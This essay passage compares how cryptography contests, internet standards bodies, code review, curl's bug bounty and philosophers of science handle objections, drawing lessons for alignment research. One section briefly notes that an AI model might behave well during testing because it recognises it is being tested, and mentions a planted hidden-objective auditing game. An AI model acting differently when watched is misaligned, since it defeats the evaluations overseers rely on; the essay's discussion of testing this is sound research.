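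NIST dropped the other seven of the 15 in 2022, but attacks had badly damaged only two of them, Rainbow and GeMSS. FrodoKEM was secure as far as anyone knew, and Alagic and colleagues called its cautious design "laudable", but it was too slow and bulky. NIST was also confident in the security of a scheme called NTRU, but it wanted only one scheme of that type and chose Kyber. It said it might switch to NTRU if it couldn't settle the patent claims that affected Kyber.

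NIST's 2022 report lets readers distinguish sound schemes that NIST dropped, such as NTRU, from broken ones, such as GeMSS, which they couldn't do from a forum thread that has gone silent. Somebody who needs NTRU later can pick it up again. NIST isn't always this thorough. *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) explains mainly why 14 schemes advanced and doesn't give detailed reasons for rejecting the rest.

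### Rainbow

Rainbow was one of three signature schemes among the seven finalists of 2020. Its designers had published it in 2005, and it extended an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar. In that scheme, signing a message means solving a set of equations with two kinds of variable. The equations may multiply vinegar variables by each other or by oil variables, but never oil by oil. A toy example with one of each is

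*v*² + 3*vx* = 10

where *v* is vinegar and *x* is oil. The signer picks any value for *v*, say 2, which leaves 4 + 6*x* = 10, so *x* = 1. With many variables this is still easy, because fixing the vinegar leaves only linear equations. The signer publishes the equations with all the variables mixed together, so an outsider can't tell which are which and seems to face a much harder problem.

Rainbow arranges the variables in layers that the signer solves one after another. This makes signatures smaller and quicker to check, but it also gives attackers more structure to exploit. Ward Beullens, then at KU Leuven, found a way to exploit it early in the third round. NIST estimated that his attack reduced the computation needed to break Rainbow by a factor of between a million (2²⁰) and 36 quadrillion (2⁵⁵), not counting memory use. His paper, *Improved cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow*, also gave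 a simpler description of both schemes, which he hoped would help others attack them.

Rainbow stayed in the contest, though weakened. In February 2022 Beullens, who had moved to IBM, announced a better attack that recovered the secret key at Rainbow's lowest strength level in 53 hours on a laptop. By then Rainbow was about 17 years old and had been in the contest for over four years, and NIST's decision was little more than four months away.

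Rainbow's designers could have restored its security by making the keys larger, but this would have made it less efficient than plain Oil and Vinegar. That left little reason to use Rainbow, and NIST dropped it. The break did little harm outside the contest. SandboxAQ's *Recent Updates in PQC and Why We Should Learn to Love Cryptanalysis* mentions only two uses of Rainbow, in a version of some VPN software and a cryptocurrency.

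Beullens's paper won the early-career award at Crypto 2022, one of the field's main conferences. He also helped design MAYO, which is another descendant of Oil and Vinegar and is still in the signature contest. Someone in his position can earn a reputation for both breaking schemes and building them.

### SIKE

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on keys, lasted slightly longer in the contest. It was based on a protocol that Luca De Feo, David Jao and Jérôme Plût began developing in 2011. On 5 July 2022 NIST kept it for the fourth round, and Alagic and colleagues described it as promising but still relatively new. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack on it 25 days later.

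In SIKE, Alice and Bob start from the same public elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together by a fixed rule. Each follows a secret chain of maps to another curve and publishes that curve. Each also publishes where the secret maps send certain points, so that both can calculate the same key. Finding the chain from the final curve alone is hard. Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, avoided this problem by using the extra points.

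Their program guesses a small piece of Bob's key and uses the points to build another chain of maps. If the guess is right, the chain ends by splitting into two separate curves, by a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. A wrong guess should almost never do this, so the program can confirm one piece of the key before moving to the next.

At SIKE's highest strength level, Bob's key has 239 digits in base 3. Trying every key could take 3²³⁹ ≈ 10¹¹⁴ guesses. The attack has to find the first six digits together but can then find the other 233 one at a time, which takes at most about

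3⁶ + 233 × 3 = 1,428

guesses. The program broke the lowest level in 62 minutes on a single processor core and the highest in under 21 hours. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that it solved a SIKE challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000 in less than five minutes.

Critics had already been examining the weak spot. NIST's July report mentioned attacks that used the extra points against variants of the protocol, but these had not affected SIKE itself, and countermeasures seemed possible. Until someone recovered a key, the critics' concern was only a reason for further study.

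The attackers published their code, so others could check the result. Within about a week, NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* described a version in free software and called the research "truly incredible". A cryptography workshop invited Castryck to give a talk on the attack. Jao admitted that the weakness was "clearly a major blow to SIKE", as quoted in Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC*. SIKE's designers, who had announced cash prizes for attacks, later accepted that nobody should use it.

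### Why the attacks did not stop people building

In a contest with 69 entries, breaking one scheme leaves 68. The team that designed it loses years of work, but the field still gets a standard. The programmer from the first section has only one plan, so if her critics defeat it, she has no other plan to compare it with or use instead.

Entrants in a contest are rivals, and criticism among rivals reduced the number of ideas in Curhan's brainstorming experiment. But that experiment found harm while people were still coming up with ideas, and NIST's entrants had finished designing before the public attacks began.

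The definition of a break also lets cryptographers measure how much damage each attack does. Researchers broke one version of HQC during the second round, and its team removed that version and stayed in the contest. The designers of SPHINCS+ corrected a flaw in its security proof, and two attacks then cast doubt on its highest strength level. NIST chose SPHINCS+ anyway and said it would consider the attacks when deciding which versions to standardise. ARC's worst-case standard is all-or-nothing, but NIST could judge how much of a scheme an attack had damaged and whether the rest was still worth having.

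The absence of a successful attack counts in a scheme's favour only if people have tried to break it. The signature scheme Picnic relied on a new cipher that researchers had studied much less than AES. Nobody had broken Picnic, but NIST couldn't confidently say how strong the cipher was, which was a large part of why it preferred SPHINCS+. A similar rule would help on alignment forums, where a proposal may go unrefuted because nobody read it closely.

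NIST also had to choose something, because a quantum computer could break the existing schemes. An objection to one scheme therefore mattered only in comparison with the alternatives. SPHINCS+ is slow and its signatures are large, but NIST wanted it as a fallback because it relies on different mathematics from the other winners. NIST had meant to choose at most one of Dilithium and Falcon, but it took both because Dilithium is simpler to implement safely and Falcon's signatures are small enough to fit in a single internet packet.

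The fallback is important because a scheme that has survived years of attack can still fail. Three of the 15 schemes in the third round (Rainbow, GeMSS and SIKE) had survived more than two and a half years of public scrutiny before that round began, but all three suffered devastating attacks by the end of July 2022. If a fifth of such survivors fail, and failures are independent, the chance that two given schemes both fail is 0.2² = 4%. Schemes that share the same mathematics might fail together, so NIST wants schemes from several mathematical families.

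### The signature contest in 2026

On 14 May 2026, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed the candidates remaining in the newer contest. NIST expects this round to take about two years and plans a conference for 2027.

The nine include Oil and Vinegar and three of its relatives, one of which is MAYO. They also include SQIsign, which uses isogenies. So both of the broad approaches that had a famous break in 2022 still have candidates four years later. The attackers had defeated particular designs, and other researchers could see which feature had failed and build without it.

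NIST is still taking the breaks into account, though. According to its new status report, quoted on its public mailing list in the thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), the schemes in the Oil and Vinegar family will probably need another round. In the report, NIST also asks for a better understanding of the newer mathematical assumptions behind the SQIsign and HAWK schemes. Another poster, Daniel Apon, who had worked on NIST's 2022 report, thought researchers around the world should do this work, with NIST as the judge.

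### What an alignment contest would need

The organisers of an alignment contest could easily copy much of this. They could require complete entries, publish every attack, set dates, and pay both builders and breakers. ARC paid builders in 2022.

The definition of a break is much harder to copy. When Castryck and Decru's program printed a key, anyone could check that it was correct. Suppose the programmer enters her plan, and a critic shows that her raters approved an AI's suggestion to replace a hospital's scheduling software. The critic thinks the suggestion is harmful, but the programmer thinks it is sensible. To decide who is right, the judges would have to know which suggestions are harmful, but her plan is flawed because people can't always tell.

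The organisers could get around this by planting the answer, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a hidden objective for its auditing game. They might hide a known security hole in some software and have a model recommend the software. An attacker would win by getting the recommendation past the programmer's raters. Researchers could use this testable definition of a break today, but it covers only harms that the organisers know how to plant. The most worrying harms may be ones nobody has thought of.

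Cryptographers face a version of this problem because they are defending against quantum computers much larger than any they can test. They can still estimate the computing resources an attack would need, because they agree on a mathematical description of what a quantum computer can do. Nobody has a comparable description of an AI far more capable than today's. Researchers who disagree about whether good behaviour in current models will carry over to stronger ones are arguing about what such a description should contain.

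A signature scheme also follows the same equations in a contest as in use, but an AI model might behave well in a contest because it can tell it is being tested. The judges would then need evidence about why it behaved well, which a record of failed attacks doesn't provide.

NIST's choice also matters because governments and companies widely adopt its standards. No organisation has similar influence over how AI companies align their models, so a company could keep using a method that lost an alignment contest. The contest would still help a company that wanted to know which method to use, but its choice of winner would have much less influence than NIST's.

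We can't tell from NIST's record which feature matters most, because its contests had all of them, along with a large community of trained attackers. The process is also slow. NIST took more than seven and a half years from its call for entries to its first post-quantum standards. At that speed, an alignment contest that began now would finish in 2034. Contests on narrow problems with a clear score, such as ARC's challenge to estimate a network's average output, could run much faster.

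## How software and internet standards limit what an objection can block

Most engineers can't define failure as exactly as NIST does for a signature scheme, but they still have to decide which objections should stop a design. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has rules for this, and so does Google. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, also had workable rules until AI let people write objections with almost no effort.

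### Rough consensus in the IETF

The IETF has participants but no formal members, so nobody can say who would be entitled to vote. Its working groups settle technical questions mainly by discussion on mailing lists, and a chair decides when a group has reached agreement. In 1992 Dave Clark summed up the approach as "rough consensus and running code". *Running code* means that working products count for more than theoretical designs, and *rough consensus* means that a group can go ahead despite an objection that it has properly considered.

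Resnick (2014) explains the second idea in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, published as RFC (Request for Comments) 7282. Resnick distinguishes *addressing* an objection, which means examining it and giving a reasoned answer, from *accommodating* it, which means changing the design. A group must address every serious technical objection, but it doesn't have to accommodate them all.

One of his hypothetical cases, filled out with his advice to chairs, goes like this:

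1. The chair asks whether anyone can't live with protocol X. Resnick prefers this to asking whether everyone is happy with X, which invites complaints from people who merely like something else better.
2. A participant objects that X is a complicated hack and that protocol Y is cleaner and easier to code.
3. The group discusses the reasons. Others agree that Y is more elegant, but they already have a lot of code similar to X, and nobody has tested whether different products using Y would work together.
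4. The objector still disagrees. The chair checks that the group has taken the objection seriously, that it understands what it gives up by keeping X, and that X meets the technical requirements.
5. The chair declares rough consensus for X and explains to the objector why the group won't change the design.
6. The objector can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid reason to do so.

The objector was right about Y's elegance and the group said so, but that wasn't a good enough reason to switch.

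Consensus doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. Resnick says that if a few participants warn that a protocol will congest the network and nobody answers them, there is no consensus, even if 100 others write that the document is ready. The group also has to deal with a serious objection when the person who raised it has disappeared or given up arguing.

One hundred objectors can also lose to five supporters. In Resnick's example, a participant whose algorithm the group has rejected recruits 100 people, mostly from the same company, to post in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information, and nobody replies. The chair can then go ahead, because the group has already answered the only objection.

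Resnick admits that this last case is controversial, and RFC 7282 is advice, not binding procedure. An older IETF document said the dominant view should generally prevail. A reviewer complained in *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) that the draft changed the IETF's practice while claiming to clarify it. Resnick concedes in the final version that many working groups don't follow its principles. The RFC is therefore better evidence of what experienced engineers think the rule should be than of how well the rule works.

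### How much depends on the chair

The earlier illustration shows what a chair could add. In it, ten critics each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound plan and a 30% chance of catching an unsound one. When it took two objections to stop a plan, 74% of sound plans survived and the critics caught 85% of unsound ones.

Now suppose that a single objection can stop a plan, but only if the chair upholds it. The chair correctly dismisses 80% of mistaken objections and wrongly dismisses 10% of sound ones, judging each independently. A sound plan survives with probability

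(1 − 0.1 × 0.2)¹⁰ ≈ 82%

and an unsound plan gets caught with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 96%

This is better on both counts than requiring two objections. But a chair who decides by tossing a coin gets 60% and 80%, which are both worse. The rule's results depend on the chair's judgment, and a chair with a blind spot for one kind of objection will make the same mistake about every objection of that kind.

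IETF chairs can consult other experts, the group's charter, or a published list of requirements. Someone chairing a discussion of the programmer's plan would have no agreed requirements, so they could not look up, for example, whether her raters must be able to judge every suggestion or only the dangerous ones.

### Code review at Google

At Google, someone other than the author must review a change before it enters the company's shared code. Google published its review guidelines, though it archived the public copy in November 2025, according to gu-log (2026). *Code review* reproduces their main standard, which is that reviewers should favour approving a change once it "definitely improves the overall code health of the system", even if it isn't perfect. Reviewers can still reject a well-designed feature they don't want in their system.

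The guidelines give a practical reason for this, which Slab's *google code review* also includes. If reviewers make it very hard to get any change accepted, programmers have less incentive to make future improvements. Google's *Critique*, a chapter on the company's review software, likewise says that code review "is not for slowing others down".

Google tells code reviewers to start minor comments with "Nit:", short for nitpick, so the author knows she can ignore them and they don't hold up the change. If several approaches are equally good, the author chooses. Reviewers should respond within one working day. If they can't agree with the author, the two should talk directly and, if they still disagree, ask someone more senior to decide.

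Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied about nine million reviewed changes at Google. The median change altered 24 lines, and the median review took less than four hours from start to finish. Fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer. Reviews can be this short largely because the changes are small. The programmer's plan is much larger. It took her three months of evenings and covers everything from training to who makes the final decision. She would probably get more useful reviews if she posted one piece at a time.

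In *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review* (2020), Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed 1,317 Google developers about "pushback", meaning unnecessary personal conflict while a reviewer is blocking a change. Pushback was relatively rare but did harm when it happened. The researchers tried to predict it from review logs, using the number of rounds, the time reviewers spent, and the time the author spent getting the change through.

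These measures picked out most of the bad reviews but also many harmless ones. Suppose 20 in 1,000 reviews go badly, and the measures flag 18 of them along with 100 others. Only about 15% of the warnings are then correct. Such warnings are accurate enough to justify suggesting that two people take a break or bring in a colleague, but not to justify punishing a reviewer. A forum could use them in the same way, by inviting a third person into an exchange that has gone on for many rounds.

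Google's reviewers and authors also share an employer, and an author can count on a reply. A LessWrong commenter has no obligation to the programmer, so the site could adopt the "Nit:" label much more easily than the one-day limit.

### The flood of reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago. He estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and elsewhere, so a serious security flaw could do great harm. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported such flaws, an arrangement called a *bug bounty*. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that payments would stop on 31 January.

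The bounty had worked well for years. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards, according to his blog's *Tag Archives*. Even then, most reports were wrong. Of the first 477, 73 described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described neither. But the worst were easy to recognise, and the team could usually dismiss them in a few minutes.

AI made mistaken reports long and plausible. One that arrived in December 2025 had 736 lines, as Stenberg noted in a weekly update. During 2025 the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team, for anything from 30 minutes to three hours each. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of work per report, so the team's effort for each real vulnerability was roughly:

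| Share of reports confirmed | Reports per real vulnerability | Hours of work per real vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | 10–80 |
| 5% | 20 | 30–240 |

Some members of the curl team had only about three hours a week for the project. If someone spent five minutes getting an AI to write a report, the team needed 18 to 144 times as long to check it. For LessWrong, Habryka guessed that answering a comment takes 5 times as long as writing it. Stenberg also complained that many reporters argued at length for their findings but wouldn't help write a fix.

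The project stopped the payments, moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and said it would keep banning and publicly ridiculing people who submitted AI-written nonsense. It decided against charging a fee per report, partly because a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. In the month on GitHub it received only eight reports, one of them real, according to Stenberg's update of 27 February 2026. But GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so on 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

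The nonsense reports then almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising. By late May the project was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg wrote that their quality was far higher than ever. The share of reports confirmed was back to about 15–16%, according to a summary of daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*.

It is hard to say how much ending the bounty helped. When someone asked what curl had changed, a reply apparently from Stenberg's account, bagder, said "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Other projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, hadn't had a comparable flood in 2025, so money alone can't explain curl's.

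The team got no rest when the reports improved, because a real flaw takes more work than a false one. Someone has to write a fix, find out which versions have the problem, and publish an explanation. Stenberg was spending almost all his time on this, and his wife worried about his hours. Even if a field received only well-founded criticism, it could still get more than its builders can use.

In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the curl project would accept vulnerability reports in July only through paid support contracts. He summed up the result as "fine" in *What the bliss taught us* (2026). The team had feared a surge of reports when it reopened, but only seven arrived that week, one of them real, according to Stenberg's next update.

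The curl project was also somewhat lucky. On 15 September, someone at Anthropic reported one of its worst flaws in years, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. If the report had come on 1 July, it would have waited a month. The team confirmed the flaw within hours because the reporter supplied a complete working demonstration. In the spring, the team had spent several hours checking five "confirmed" vulnerabilities from an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model and found that only one was real.

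From 26 October 2026, the project wants people to report less serious flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, which is why reports of more serious ones will stay private.

### Rules for proposals and critiques

These groups answer the same questions in different ways:

| | IETF (RFC 7282) | Google | curl |
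|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to show what | Objectors give technical reasons, and the group must answer them | Authors show that a change improves the code | Reporters show that a flaw is real |
| What blocks | A serious technical objection that nobody has answered | A change that doesn't improve the code, or an unwanted feature | A mistake that makes the automated checks fail |
| Who decides | The chair, subject to appeal | The reviewer, then someone senior | The security team |
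| Time limit | None | One working day to respond | A first response within 24 hours |
| How easy it is to undo a mistake | Hard once many products use a standard | Usually easy | Easy to issue a fix, but old copies stay in use |

The rule that transfers most easily is that critics should make their claims easy to check. Stenberg asks for a short explanation written by a person, a script that triggers the flaw, and, if possible, a suggested fix. Without the script, the team has to write one. Code contributed to curl also has to pass about 200 automated checks before a maintainer spends time on it.

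Strictly requiring a working demonstration would go too far in alignment, because it would exclude every objection about systems that nobody has built yet. The IETF doesn't require one. In Resnick's example, the participants who warn about congestion are predicting what a protocol will do on a network that isn't using it yet. They have to explain what will go wrong and why, and the group then has to reply. Critics of the programmer's plan could similarly name the assumption that fails and describe a case where it fails.

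Somebody also has to be able to close a dispute. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* says that the team explains why it rejects a report, and that a reporter who disagrees about whether a flaw belongs in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities can appeal to MITRE, which settles such disputes. The first appeal against curl began on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked the project for its reasons three times before agreeing with curl on 24 June. The appeal was slow, but it didn't hold up any work because curl had already fixed the bug in December.

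Google's main standard depends heavily on being able to undo mistakes. If a reviewer approves a change that turns out to be bad, someone can usually revert it. A month of experiments on a small model is similar, because failure wastes little more than the month. The programmer could therefore set a date and begin then unless someone has given her a good reason not to.

Silence shouldn't count as approval for a method that will control a dangerous system. Its developers should have to answer every serious objection before the launch, however long that takes, and someone who doesn't gain from the launch should judge the answers. "Better than what we have now" is also a risky standard here. A company might respond to a slightly safer method by launching a much more powerful system than it otherwise would, which could increase the overall danger.

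Resnick's duty to answer objections is useful in both situations, but the standard for a blocking objection should differ between them. The programmer could ask her commenters to mark each objection as a reason not to run the experiment, a reason not to rely on the result, or a nit. Most of the ten commenters would probably choose the second label. The two who linked to old posts might have a reason to stop the experiment if somebody has already run it.

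## How much criticism a young scientific idea should face

NIST's attackers and Google's reviewers judge finished work. The programmer's plan is much younger, and rules for handling objections don't settle how early she should have to face them. Philosophers of science argued about this at a symposium Karl Popper chaired in London in July 1965. Lakatos and Musgrave (1970) published the papers in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, some of which contributors finished only years after the symposium.

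### Popper, Kuhn and Lakatos

Popper held that science consists of bold conjectures controlled by criticism. A bold conjecture could easily turn out false, and a severe test is one that it would probably fail if it were false. One of his favourite examples was the eclipse expedition of 1919, which checked whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight as much as Einstein's theory predicted. Popper also wanted scientists to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. But he didn't want them to abandon it at the first objection. He thought "the dogmatic scientist has an important role to play", because people who give in too easily never find out how strong their theories are.

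Thomas Kuhn replied that tests of this kind are rare. In what he called *normal science*, a researcher takes the accepted theory for granted and uses it to solve a puzzle, such as which part of laboratory rats' diet is making them obese. If her guess fails, her colleagues blame her, not the theory. Ancient Greek philosophers argued constantly about fundamentals, as philosophers and many social scientists still do. Mathematicians and astronomers, however, had turned to solving puzzles by the Hellenistic period. Kuhn concluded that "the abandonment of critical discourse" marks the point when a field becomes a science. The debates return only in a crisis, when repeated failures make people doubt the theory itself.

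This conclusion gives little support to people who think alignment researchers argue too much. In Kuhn's account, scientists can stop arguing about fundamentals because they share criteria for when a puzzle has been solved. Alignment researchers mostly lack shared criteria, and telling them to stop debating wouldn't create any. Kuhn's view does suggest that arguments will die down in any part of the field that gets an agreed test, such as the ten measurable faults that Chen and colleagues gave their AI agents.

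Popper regarded normal science as a danger and disputed Kuhn's history. He pointed out that physicists had held rival theories of matter since antiquity and had argued about them fruitfully. He also denied that people must agree on fundamentals before they can discuss them rationally. On his view, a field without settled methods should argue about its methods openly, as long as people say what would show that they are wrong.

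Imre Lakatos tried to keep Popper's standards while accepting Kuhn's observation that theories survive a lot of contrary evidence. He judged whole *research programmes*, each with a hard core of ideas that its supporters don't give up and a belt of extra assumptions that they can change. A programme is *progressive* if its new versions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and *degenerating* if its supporters only patch it after each failure. Lakatos thought that a failed prediction alone shouldn't end a programme, but that researchers have an objective reason to drop it when a rival explains its successes and also predicts more.

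A young programme may need a long time to get that far. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of atoms, lagged for decades behind a theory that described heat without atoms. It overtook its rival in 1905 by explaining Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Lakatos therefore wanted scientists to treat young programmes leniently and shelter them for a while from established rivals.

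He also described a mistaken refutation. In 1881 Albert Michelson announced that his experiment had disproved the stationary ether, a motionless substance through which light supposedly travelled. Hendrik Lorentz showed that Michelson had miscalculated, because the theory predicted an effect only half as large as the one he had looked for. Physicists eventually abandoned the ether, but the 1881 experiment hadn't given them sufficient reason to.

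Lakatos knew that readers might suspect his leniency meant "anything goes". He set no time limit on it, so supporters of a hopeless programme can always ask for another year. But critics can still check whether a programme is progressive or degenerating. Suppose the programmer responds to the objection about her raters by having a second AI argue against each suggestion. If she predicts that raters will then catch planted harms they used to miss, and they do, her plan is progressing. It would be degenerating if she instead just added a rule against whichever harmful suggestion a commenter mentioned last.

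Lakatos's requirement that a failing programme be given up only when a rival can replace it suits alignment less well. Physicists usually had an older theory that worked for many purposes, whereas every current approach to aligning very capable AI might be inadequate. If so, researchers could have good reason to abandon an agenda before anyone has a better one. Leniency also only justifies working on an idea, not relying on it. Refine offered newcomers three months of something like the leniency Lakatos recommended, which is very short compared with his examples.

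### Kronig and the spinning electron

Wolfgang Pauli was one of the most feared critics in twentieth-century physics, and two stories about him show how an objection can affect a new idea. The first began in January 1925, when Ralph Kronig, a young physicist from Columbia University, visited Tübingen. According to a recollection by Hendrik Casimir, reproduced in *Ralph Kronig*, Kronig's host showed him a letter from Pauli containing the essence of the exclusion principle. Under this principle, no two electrons in an atom can have the same four quantum numbers, the labels that describe an electron's state. The fourth number had no obvious physical meaning.

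Kronig thought the electron might be spinning. This would make it a tiny magnet, which could explain why some lines in atomic spectra come in close pairs. He took the idea to Pauli, who ridiculed it, and Kronig didn't publish.

The idea faced serious objections. Lakatos notes that points on the electron's surface would have had to move faster than light, and says Kronig held back because he thought the idea inadmissible. The predicted gap between the paired lines was also wrong by a factor of two.

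That autumn Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck had the same idea in Leiden. In his 1971 lecture *The discovery of the electron spin*, Goudsmit recalls knowing a lot about spectra but very little theory. When Uhlenbeck told him that the electron must have a fourth degree of freedom, he asked what a degree of freedom was. In *Fifty Years of Spin*, Uhlenbeck describes their note for the journal *Naturwissenschaften* as a one-page letter dated 17 October 1925.

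Then Lorentz pointed out that a spinning electron conflicted with classical electrodynamics, and Uhlenbeck asked Paul Ehrenfest, his and Goudsmit's supervisor, not to submit their note. Ehrenfest had already sent it. Leiden University quotes him as telling them they were "both young enough to be able to afford a stupidity". Goudsmit remembered only that Ehrenfest said the idea might be wrong but that they had no reputation to lose.

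Werner Heisenberg soon wrote to ask what they had done about the factor of two. Goudsmit had no idea what he meant, because they hadn't attempted the calculation. He later thought this was lucky, since the answer would have been wrong. In 1926 Llewellyn Thomas showed that the missing factor came from relativity. Thomas's work persuaded Pauli, who had still not accepted spin. Physicists kept the spin and eventually gave up the picture of a little rotating ball, so the objection about the speed of light no longer applied.

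Thomas wrote to Goudsmit that Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck had been lucky to publish the idea of a spinning electron before Pauli heard about it. Goudsmit agreed that Ehrenfest would have told Kronig to publish. But he pointed out that the evidence that later convinced people, including a new interpretation of the hydrogen spectrum, didn't exist when Kronig had the idea. Kronig wrote two articles against Goudsmit and Uhlenbeck's note. At least three other physicists had considered a rotating electron. Kronig probably lost a great deal of credit because of Pauli's ridicule, but it delayed physics by at most about nine months.

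Discouraging a person can do more harm than discouraging an idea. In the same lecture, Goudsmit recalls that the young Enrico Fermi came back from a semester in Göttingen so disheartened that he meant to give up physics. Uhlenbeck persuaded him to talk to Ehrenfest first. Fermi stayed in Leiden for two or three months, and Ehrenfest's encouragement convinced him that he was a competent physicist. Somebody else would probably have thought of electron spin within a year or so, but nobody could have replaced everything Fermi went on to do.

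### Pauli's question about mass

In the second story, Chen Ning Yang wanted to extend a principle from electromagnetism. Physicists knew that a certain symmetry of charged matter determines how it interacts with light. Yang hoped that a similar symmetry between protons and neutrons would determine the forces between them. Adler (2025), in *Chen Ning Yang Retrospective*, quotes him as saying that his first attempts, as a student, "led to a mess". He gave up but kept returning to the problem. In 1954 he shared an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory with Robert Mills, and they found that adding one simple term to an equation removed the mess.

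Their theory required new particles to carry the force, as photons carry the electromagnetic force. Some had electric charge, and all seemed to have no mass. Experimenters should already have seen such light charged particles, but they hadn't.

Yang gave a seminar on the theory in Princeton in late February 1954. He had barely started writing on the blackboard when Pauli asked what the mass of the new field was, and Yang said that they didn't know. Pauli already knew the difficulty well. He had worked out the essentials of the same theory the previous summer, in letters that Straumann (2000) describes in *On Pauli's Invention of Non-Abelian Kaluza-Klein Theory in 1953*, and had given two seminars on it in Zürich. He didn't publish because he was convinced that the particles would always be massless. After Yang's seminar, Pauli wrote to him that he was still "disgusted and discouraged" by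 this.

In *Conservation of Isotopic Spin and Isotopic Gauge Invariance*, Yang and Mills (1954) admit that they have no satisfactory answer about the mass of the particle their theory predicts. They explain why the usual arguments don't settle it and which masses experiments would already rule out.

The abstract of *Yang-Mills for historians and philosophers* calls the problem a "show-stopping defect" of the 1954 theory. 4gravitons' *C. N. Yang, Dead at 103* (2025) explains that the theory was mathematically sound but didn't seem to match anything in the real world. Over a decade later, work by Peter Higgs showed how such particles could have mass, which allowed physicists to describe the weak nuclear force with a Yang–Mills theory. The strong nuclear force also turned out to be described by a Yang–Mills theory, one whose particles are massless but stay trapped inside larger ones, such as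 protons. By Adler's count, other theorists took two decades to solve the problem of mass and related problems.

Pauli's objection was correct and important. He treated it as a reason not to publish his own version, while Yang and Mills put the objection in their paper, where other people could work on it. The programmer could do the same by opening her post with the best objection she knows and saying she can't answer it yet. Several of her ten commenters could then skip that objection and look for something she had missed.

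### How such stories are selected

Both stories are famous because the idea turned out to be right. If Pauli also ridiculed other ideas in 1925 that were wrong, he saved people some work, but historians would have had little reason to record it. The history of spin includes ideas that few people remember. In 1924 Alfred Landé, Kronig's host in Tübingen, explained some of the same paired lines with a special rule that Lakatos considered ad hoc. Several years before the Leiden note, Arthur Compton suggested that electrons might rotate, for reasons that Goudsmit called "totally erroneous".

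Goudsmit complained that historians like to look for someone who had Einstein's theory before Einstein and kept it hidden. A fairer way to judge Pauli would be to list every idea he is known to have dismissed and count how many were sound. A historian could attempt this using his letters, which fill several published volumes, though they would miss anyone who was too nervous to approach him. Without such a count, the stories show that a good idea can survive a correct objection, but not how often critics stop good ideas.

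### Zollman's model of a research community

A mathematical model avoids this problem because its designer knows which idea is better and can run the history thousands of times. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, adapted such a model from economics. His researchers choose between two methods, share their results, and update their beliefs. With simpler, invented numbers, it works like this:

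1. Everybody knows that method A succeeds half the time. Method B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and nobody knows which.
2. Each researcher starts with her own probability that B is the better method.
3. In each round, she makes ten attempts with whichever method she currently thinks is better.
4. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to.
5. She updates her probability by Bayes' rule and begins another round.

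A success with B is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if B is the better method, and a failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is the worse one. So after *s* successes and *f* failures,

new odds = old odds × 1.5<sup>*s* − *f*</sup>

Suppose B is better, but only two researchers believe it. Ana gives it a 60% chance and Ben gives it 80%. Ana gets three successes and seven failures. A run at least this bad happens about 5% of the time. It multiplies her odds by 1.5⁻⁴ ≈ 0.2, so her probability falls to 23% and she switches to A. Ben gets five successes and five failures, so his own results leave him at 80%.

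If Ben also sees Ana's results, his odds on B fall from 4 to about 0.8, or a 44% chance, so he switches to A too. Nobody is using B any more, and trying A gives no evidence about B, so the community will never discover its mistake.

If Ben isn't linked to Ana, he carries on with B. Its advantage will probably show in his later results, and the colleagues who see them may try B. Their results can then persuade their own colleagues, and eventually Ana. Zollman found that communities in which everyone saw everyone's results agreed faster than communities with fewer links, but settled on the worse method more often.

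Zollman doesn't conclude that researchers should permanently ignore one another. In a later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), he found that a community could also keep testing both methods if its members began with extreme beliefs that took a lot of evidence to change. But if they also had few links to one another, they could stay divided indefinitely. It helps for researchers to disagree long enough to test both methods properly, and then agree. This gives some support to Popper's defence of dogmatic scientists, provided they eventually change their minds.

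In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how general the result was by varying the size of the community, the number of attempts in each round and the difference between the methods. Fewer links helped only in a narrow range of cases where learning was hard, because there were few researchers, little data per round, or hardly any difference between the methods. In other cases, communities that shared everything were about as reliable and reached agreement sooner.

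In the example, the better method gets fewer than five successes in ten attempts about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, it gets fewer than 50 successes less than 2% of the time. When misleading results are that rare, withholding them from anyone has little benefit.

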